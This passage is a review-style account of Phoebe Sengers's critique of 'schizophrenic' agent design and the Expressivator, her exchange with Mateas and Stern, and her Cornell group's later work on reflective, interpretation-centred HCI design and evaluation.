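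*Façade* came closer, because its characters answer what the player types. Wardrip-Fruin reproduced a transcript in which a player answered the telephone and otherwise behaved normally, but said only "Brains". Trip's mother, on the line, did not recognise the voice and hung up, and the drama mostly carried on as planned. The program sorted each remark into one of a limited set of acts, such as agreeing, thanking or mentioning a topic. Mateas and Stern estimated that it failed to understand the player about 30 percent of the time. Grace and Trip could deflect a remark they had no response for, but they could not work out with the player what it meant.

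In *Computational hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert, Antoniak and 35 others (2026) draw on hermeneutics, the humanities' theory of interpretation, to argue that generative AI systems have to cope with the fact that meaning depends on context, that several interpretations can be valid at once, and that interpretations conflict. They want evaluations that run repeatedly and involve people. Their proposal resembles Sengers's claim that one can judge an agent only together with its makers and observers, though the emphasis on several valid interpretations is closer to Petit Mal than to the Patient. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because hermeneutics is much older than either work. Sengers took it partly from the antipsychiatrists, who wanted psychiatry to rest on interpretation.

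### Schizophrenia as the name of a fault

In her essay, Sengers called schizophrenia "a loaded term" but used it to draw attention to the connection between how researchers build agents and patients' feeling of being machines, a feeling the psychologist Pierre Janet had described in 1889. She acknowledged some differences between agents and patients. An agent presumably does not mind being in pieces, she wrote, but for patients the feeling is intensely painful. She also pointed out that Laing's "partial systems" were his way of explaining what Julie said, and that nobody could know Julie's experience directly.

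Sengers's comparison of AI with institutional psychiatry still depends on antipsychiatry, whose account of schizophrenia is disputed. Laing made the modest claim that a patient's behaviour often makes more sense in the context of her life. He also made a bolder claim, that psychiatry reinforces the illness by dividing patients into symptoms. Sengers relied on both, since she concluded that AI and psychiatric institutions "share properties that lead to schizophrenia". If the bolder claim is wrong, that parallel largely fails.

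Her explanation of the agents does not depend on Laing being right about patients. His work suggested where to look, but the evidence comes from the software. A psychiatrist has to infer the causes of an illness, but anyone can open an agent's program and see that its programmers wrote the behaviours separately.

Using schizophrenia as a metaphor raises a different difficulty, because any harm falls on people who have the illness. Sengers tied the word to a criticism of how institutions treat them, but others used it more narrowly. In a message that Wardrip-Fruin published in *Façade, Petz, and The Expressivator* (2007), Mateas explained that by "schizophrenia" Sengers meant agents switching behaviours in a way that has an internal logic but is "completely inscrutable to an outside observer". By that definition, the characters in *Façade* do not show this fault when they follow the player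 to a new subject, but they would if they then jumped back to the old one without a transition.

This definition is clear and useful, but it doesn't need to refer to an illness. "Incoherence" would describe the technical problem equally well. Sengers could fairly answer that a neutral word would hide her point that a hospital and a laboratory can break up living activity in the same way. But that defends only her own use of the term. Using it as shorthand for a programming problem keeps the stigma of the illness without saying anything about patients.

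### Whether the engineering needed the theory

Wardrip-Fruin asked Mateas and Stern by email how their work related to the Expressivator. Stern had worked on virtual pets at PF Magic before joining Mateas on *Façade*. He replied that the company's Petz and Babyz characters had small behaviours to link one activity to the next. After eating and before playing, for example, a pet might look around for something to do, or look to the player for reassurance. He said the idea "wasn't motivated from a theoretical standpoint". It seemed to him obviously necessary for a lifelike character, and he found it by repeatedly revising the design and playing it himself. By 1998, the year of Sengers's thesis, he had also written behaviours that switched other behaviours on and off.

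Mateas liked critical readings of AI and found it interesting that Sengers had reached the problem through critical theory. But he called showing a character's inner life "bread-and-butter to designers and artists", and he thought anyone who took art and design seriously would run into such requirements.

The two routes were partly connected. Stern had read the Oz Project's papers before he started on the pets, and he modelled his software on Hap and Em. He described his transitions as simple and ad hoc. Wardrip-Fruin considered the Expressivator more principled, although Mateas also called Sengers's metalevel controls "ad hoc" because she had not built them into the language. The transitions also differ in content. A pet that looks around after a meal shows that it is ready for something else, while the Patient's glances at the clock and the timetable show why it starts to exercise. Sengers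 reached that version after going back to both animation and narrative psychology, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the theory.

Sengers had suggested that doubtful engineers treat the theory as "a kind of heuristic". Disputes about psychiatry then don't affect the software, because a heuristic only has to lead to something useful. But this concedes a good deal, because the theory must then be compared with other heuristics. Stern's was to play the game and see what looked wrong, and it led him to much the same result with less reading. Treating the theory as a heuristic also falls short of Agre's aim, which Sengers quoted in her reply to Mateas, that "the relevance of philosophical critique becomes evident as a technical matter". If playtesting could have produced a transition that works, the transition doesn't make the critique's relevance evident.

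There is a stronger defence in Sengers's essay, where she explained why AI researchers had overlooked the audience. She wrote that science values simplification, and that one way to simplify is to separate the thing under study from its surroundings. Most researchers, in her view, had no training in dealing with social questions, and she did not accuse anyone of hiding them. On this account, the theory was useful because it explained why capable programmers in several laboratories had missed something that a game designer noticed by playing. Stern's experience fits that explanation well, but the explanation concerns AI as a culture, and an engineer who takes only the heuristic has no reason to consider it.

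In March 2004 Sengers discussed Warren Sack's Conversation Map, a program that charts very large online discussions, in *Phoebe Sengers responds* (Sengers, 2004). She described critical technical practice more broadly than Agre had, as any development of technology in which critical self-reflection is essential. Practitioners question their own motives as well as their methods. She wanted the resulting artefacts not only to explain but also to "make a difference in the cultural situation being addressed", and asked whether members of a newsgroup who used the map would come to understand their conversation as Sack had. The same question applies to the *Industrial Graveyard*, but Sengers could not answer it because she had no user study.

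## What did Sengers and her students carry into human-computer interaction research?

When Sengers told Mateas that her postulates about agents amounted to those of human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people use computers, she was already working on other things. One project concerned avatars, the figures that represent people in virtual spaces. Another concerned household appliances that make their owners more aware of the environment. In the same reply, Sengers listed three broader postulates that had proved useful in this work:

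1. One should evaluate a system against the social and cultural environment that shapes it and that it affects, as well as on its own technical terms.
2. Systems encode assumptions specific to a culture. These change how a system behaves, and its users experience the results.
3. Responsible design therefore involves choosing carefully which cultural assumptions to build in.

The postulates about agents ended with the claim that an agent is a representation. The later ones end with the designer's responsibility, but they still leave the choices to the designer, as the Expressivator did. Over the next few years, much of the HCI work by Sengers and her collaborators gave users a part in those choices.

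Other HCI researchers shared their interest. In 2004, CHI, the field's central conference, held a workshop called "Reflective HCI: Towards Critical Technical Practice". Mateas (2003) announced it on Grand Text Auto in *Reflective HCI Workshop*. He named Sengers as one of the organisers and explained that the workshop would explore in HCI the kind of critical reflection he pursued in AI.

### A group at Cornell

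Sengers leads the Culturally Embedded Computing group at Cornell. In *Culturally Embedded Computing*, Sengers, Kaye, Boehner and colleagues (2004) introduced the group's work by imagining a world with engineers but no architects, where buildings would stand up well but mean little to anyone. They thought researchers were inadvertently creating such a world by putting computers into everyday objects and places. They based their approach mainly on Agre's critical technical practice. The group's members came from computer science, social science, cultural studies, architecture and product design.

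Kirsten Boehner and Joseph Kaye wrote several papers with Sengers in these years. Joint authorship does not show whom she supervised, and Boehner also worked with Geri Gay of Cornell's Human Computer Interaction Group. It is safer to credit the ideas to the group than to assume Sengers taught them to her students.

One of the group's devices, the Influencing Machine, took nearly the opposite approach to the Expressivator. Visitors found a wooden mailbox, postcards of emotionally evocative art, and childlike scribbles projected on a wall. When they posted a card, its barcode altered an internal model of 22 emotions, arranged in pairs such as happy and sad, which changed the drawing and the sounds. Like the lamp in the *Industrial Graveyard*, the machine had an inner state that explained its behaviour, but the designers made that state hard to read because they wanted people to argue about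 whether a computer could have anything to do with emotion.

A married couple and the wife's friend quarrelled over whether the cards had any effect. The wife noticed a computer under the table and asked whether it was connected to the mailbox, apparently thinking that emotions could not influence a mere computer. Her husband was on the right track, but she belittled each of his suggestions. The designers came to find such exchanges more interesting than the machine's performance. Other visitors felt intimidated, particularly older people and those less used to computers.

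The group then built Miro, which displayed the mood of an office building of about 30 people as an animated version of a Joan Miró painting. It used sound levels, a survey on laptops around the building, and emotion journals that participants had kept the week before. One person interpreted a moving red swath as a tear in the emotional climate that exposed what lay behind the office's public face. But most people tried to match each input to an output and kept asking the researchers for the "right" interpretation. Those who approached Miro as art were more comfortable with its openness to interpretation than those who expected a tool.

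This result is awkward for the group. In the 1990s Sengers started from the observation that viewers want to make sense of a machine, and Miro suggests that they still want a definite answer after the designer stops providing one.

### Experience that nobody delivers

Sengers, Boehner and colleagues, including Mateas and the designer William Gaver, made the theoretical case for the change in *Experience as Interpretation* (2004). They objected to the idea that user experience is a property of software, which designers control and users passively receive. Research on computers that detect emotion often relied on a similar idea from Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver's theory of communication, in which one person forms a message and sends it through a noisy channel, and another decodes it. The group preferred theories in which people construct meaning together. In their view, a system should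 show which signals it has picked up and how it is interpreting them, so that the user can join in the interpretation, rather than announce what the user feels.

The Expressivator, with its prepackaged story and its record of what the viewer had probably understood, fits the model they rejected.

AI remained part of this programme, but in a different role. *Experience as Interpretation* proposes programs that interpret people's activity in their own idiosyncratic way and respond to it, becoming an "alien presence" that offers an unusual view of everyday life. Such a program does not need a complete model of the situation, so its makers avoid a very hard technical problem. Mateas's Office Plant #1 is close to this idea. The proposal suits art and contemplation much better than tasks where users need the program to be right.

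### Reflective design

*Reflective Design* (2005), by Sengers, Boehner and colleagues, is the group's fullest statement of method. It argues that technology should help both designers and users to reflect, which means "bringing unconscious aspects of experience to conscious awareness" so that people can make a choice about them. They took the idea from critical theory, which holds that forces such as the politics of race, gender and economics shape people's reasoning before it begins. On that view, designers cannot find their own blind spots just by thinking harder.

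They set out six principles. Designers should use reflection to find the limits of their field's practices and to examine what they personally bring to a project. They should help users reflect on their own lives, and should build technology that users can doubt, reinterpret or put to other purposes. Reflection should be part of an activity instead of a separate exercise, and designers and users should learn from each other through the technology. Under these principles, for example, a device that monitors people should not become the final authority on what they are doing.

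Sengers and her colleagues explicitly drew on Agre's method of inverting a field's central metaphor, which Sengers had already applied to agents. They used it to find what HCI had left at the margin, and they extended it. They wanted users to reflect, as well as the designers Agre had written for. They wanted criticism to continue throughout design and use, instead of turning to it when technical work reached an impasse, as Agre did. They also gave critical and technical concerns equal standing, as Sengers had already argued in her exchange with Mateas, whereas Agre treated criticism as a means to technical progress.

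Besides Agre, Sengers and her students drew on participatory design, in which users help to make the systems they will use, for its concern with the politics of design. They took the idea of provocative objects from the critical designers Tony Dunne and Fiona Raby, and playfulness from Gaver. In a related workshop paper, *Critical technical practice as a methodology for values in design* (2005), Boehner, David and colleagues offered Agre's method to HCI as a complement to approaches based on ethics.

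Boehner, Sengers and Gay applied this method to handheld museum guides. Designers of these guides generally tried to give visitors more information or tailor it to them, which left out much of a visit, including the presence of other people. In an early attempt at an alternative, the researchers let visitors add comments alongside the curator's, but few did. A common explanation was "I don't feel like what I have to say is of value." The researchers concluded that visitors, like designers, had learned to see a museum guide as a way for experts to inform novices, and that giving visitors a new way to contribute would not change this by itself.

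Next, they built on the way visitors already comment on art by stopping at one piece and walking past another. In the new version, each visitor designed a small digital imprint, which the guide left with every object the visitor selected. Later visitors could ask who else had been there as easily as who had made the object. One later visitor, seeing that a piece had attracted only one other person, "wondered if maybe they were a kindred spirit."

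That remark shows the kind of reflection the designers wanted, but it is only one remark, and their account does not compare visitors who had the imprints with those who did not. The project also shows how far Sengers had moved from her thesis. *Reflective Design* argues that critical technical practice alone would not have led to the imprints, because the existing guides delivered information reasonably well and there was no impasse to overcome. In the Oz Project, engineers had a practical reason to listen to cultural theory because their characters were incoherent, but a designer who starts without such a fault has to persuade people that something is missing.

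### Many interpretations and three paradigms

A year later, Sengers and Gaver (2006), in *Staying open to interpretation*, dropped the Expressivator's aim of getting viewers to see what the designer meant. They observed that HCI systems are often designed to convey "a single, specific, clear interpretation" of what they are for and how to use them, and argued that several interpretations, even competing ones, can usefully coexist. Under this approach, a viewer who sees something other than what the designer meant may have found a legitimate use or meaning, whereas for the Expressivator this was a failure of communication.

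Gaver, Jacob Beaver and Steve Benford had already argued in 2003 that ambiguity is a resource for design, and Sengers and her co-authors cited the argument in 2004. So she probably learned at least as much from Gaver on this point as he did from her.

*The Three Paradigms of HCI* (Harrison, Tatar and Sengers, 2007) extended the argument about interpretation to the whole field. Sengers wrote it with Steve Harrison and Deborah Tatar, both at Virginia Tech. They used Agre's account of metaphors, which he had applied to finding new things to build, to sort HCI research into three paradigms and write a history of the field. In that history, each paradigm has its own picture of what interaction is.

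In the engineering paradigm, interaction is a coupling of person and machine, and the goal is a good fit between them. In the paradigm from cognitive science, person and computer both process information, and the goal is to transfer it between them accurately and efficiently. In the third paradigm, interaction is people making meaning in a particular physical and social situation, and the goal is to support what they are doing there.

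Harrison and colleagues explained the differences with a cockpit warning system from the 1960s. All the pilots were men, so the US Air Force recorded the warnings in a woman's voice, which they would recognise at once as the emergency voice. This worked well as engineering. A cognitive researcher might classify voices by how quickly pilots respond to them. A researcher in the third paradigm would ask what it meant to choose a reputedly sultry voice, a choice that reinforced the idea that the cockpit was a male space. The question of meaning became a practical one when women became pilots, because the voice no longer stood out.

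Each paradigm also has its own test of knowledge. In the first, an engineer checks that something works. In the second, a cognitive scientist shows that a difference between experimental conditions is unlikely to be due to chance. In the third, researchers must argue for the relationship between their data and what they want to understand. Harrison and colleagues complained that CHI reviewers applied the second test to everything, so that delight, for example, did not count as a measure of success. They estimated that 30 of the 151 papers at CHI 2006 belonged to the third paradigm, while at least 90 reported quantified results.

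The figure of 30 depends on their classification, and they acknowledged that the field could be divided differently. The Expressivator is hard to classify because its storytelling viewers belong to the third paradigm and its sign-management system to the second.

### Does anything go?

If a system has no correct interpretation, it is hard to say when it has failed. The group acknowledged this problem in *Reflective Design*, and another of its case studies shows how serious it is. Kaye led a project that gave each partner in a long-distance couple a small circle on their computer screen. Clicking it turned the other partner's circle bright red, and the colour faded over twelve hours. Five couples tried it and kept daily logbooks, in which they could invent their own rating scales. One user gave the device four out of seven for "driving us apart". Another accused the researchers of spreading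 computer dependency.

At least some couples used the circles heavily, and the researchers took the scepticism as a sign that they had succeeded in encouraging reflection. But if affection and suspicion both count as success, a design can hardly fail unless it bores people.

Another system, Affector, was a video link between the offices of two friends. It altered the picture according to sensor readings so that they could convey their moods. Sengers, Boehner and Simeon Warner designed its evaluation partly to answer the suspicion that "anything goes", as Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers recalled in *Double Binds and Double Blinds* (2015). The designers were also the users and the evaluators. In *Evaluating affector*, Sengers, Boehner and colleagues explained that they could not assess the system by itself, because designers, users and evaluators were all actively changing what it meant. The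 two users kept a diary, while a third collaborator challenged them as an external evaluator. The aim was an account of how the system "came to be known or lived as a success or failure".

This is more demanding than accepting anything, since the account can be thin or unconvincing. But it still provides little evidence of how Affector would suit people who had not built it.

In *Cultural Commentators for Polyphonic Assessment* (2006), Gaver cited his paper with Sengers in arguing that assessment needs several layers, including how a design resonates emotionally and culturally. His team asked journalists and documentary filmmakers to comment on its devices without telling them what the designers intended. Three years later, in *Anatomy of a Failure*, Gaver, Bowers and colleagues compared an unsuccessful sensor system for the home with more successful designs and grouped the symptoms of failure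 under engagement, reference, accommodation, and surprise and insight. This is the best of the replies because it lets designers leave the meaning open and still recognise a bad result.

Khovanskaya and colleagues found a further difficulty in their own projects. One was a tool that displayed patterns of language in political news, which regular readers used for at least eight weeks during the 2012 US election campaign. The researchers hoped it would make people think about how every report frames its subject. They did not tell participants this, because they could not have credited the tool with reflection that their own instructions had prompted. This left participants with little help in seeing what the tool was for, and many used it to detect bias and separate opinion from fact, which assumes that unframed facts exist.

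At a farmers' market, two of the researchers put up posters of deliberately provocative proposals, including ropes and poles that would rearrange themselves to direct the crowd. The posters did not name their university, and some visitors mistook the proposals for official plans and complained to the management, which later declined any further "surveys".

Khovanskaya and colleagues traced both problems to habits that HCI had inherited from experimental psychology, such as hiding a study's purpose so that participants will not try to confirm it. The researchers had followed these habits partly to convince others in HCI, and this kept users out of the critical conversation that the projects were meant to start. They suggested telling participants about framing in future and studying how they used the tool to think about it. This change is sensible, and it returns to a sound idea behind the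 Expressivator, that people who receive no cues will fall back on a story they already know.

Khovanskaya and colleagues nevertheless judged that critical work had done better in HCI than in AI, where researchers had adopted Agre's techniques but ignored his critique. In HCI, critical work had become "a vibrant research program", with enough sympathetic reviewers to protect unusual methods. Sengers was one of those colleagues, so the judgment was not neutral, and some of the growth came from other influences. Paul Dourish, whose book *Where the Action Is* strongly influenced the field, cited Agre directly.

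Researchers have continued to argue over evaluation. Marentakis, Pirrò and Weger (2017) looked for ways to assess interactive art that has no intended interpretation, and described themselves as "trying to stay open to interpretation", which echoes Sengers and Gaver's title. Crabtree's *H is for Human and How (Not) To Evaluate Qualitative Research* (2024) responded to concern among HCI researchers that reviewers still judge interpretive studies by measurement and metrics. Harrison, Tatar and Sengers had made much the same complaint 17 years earlier.
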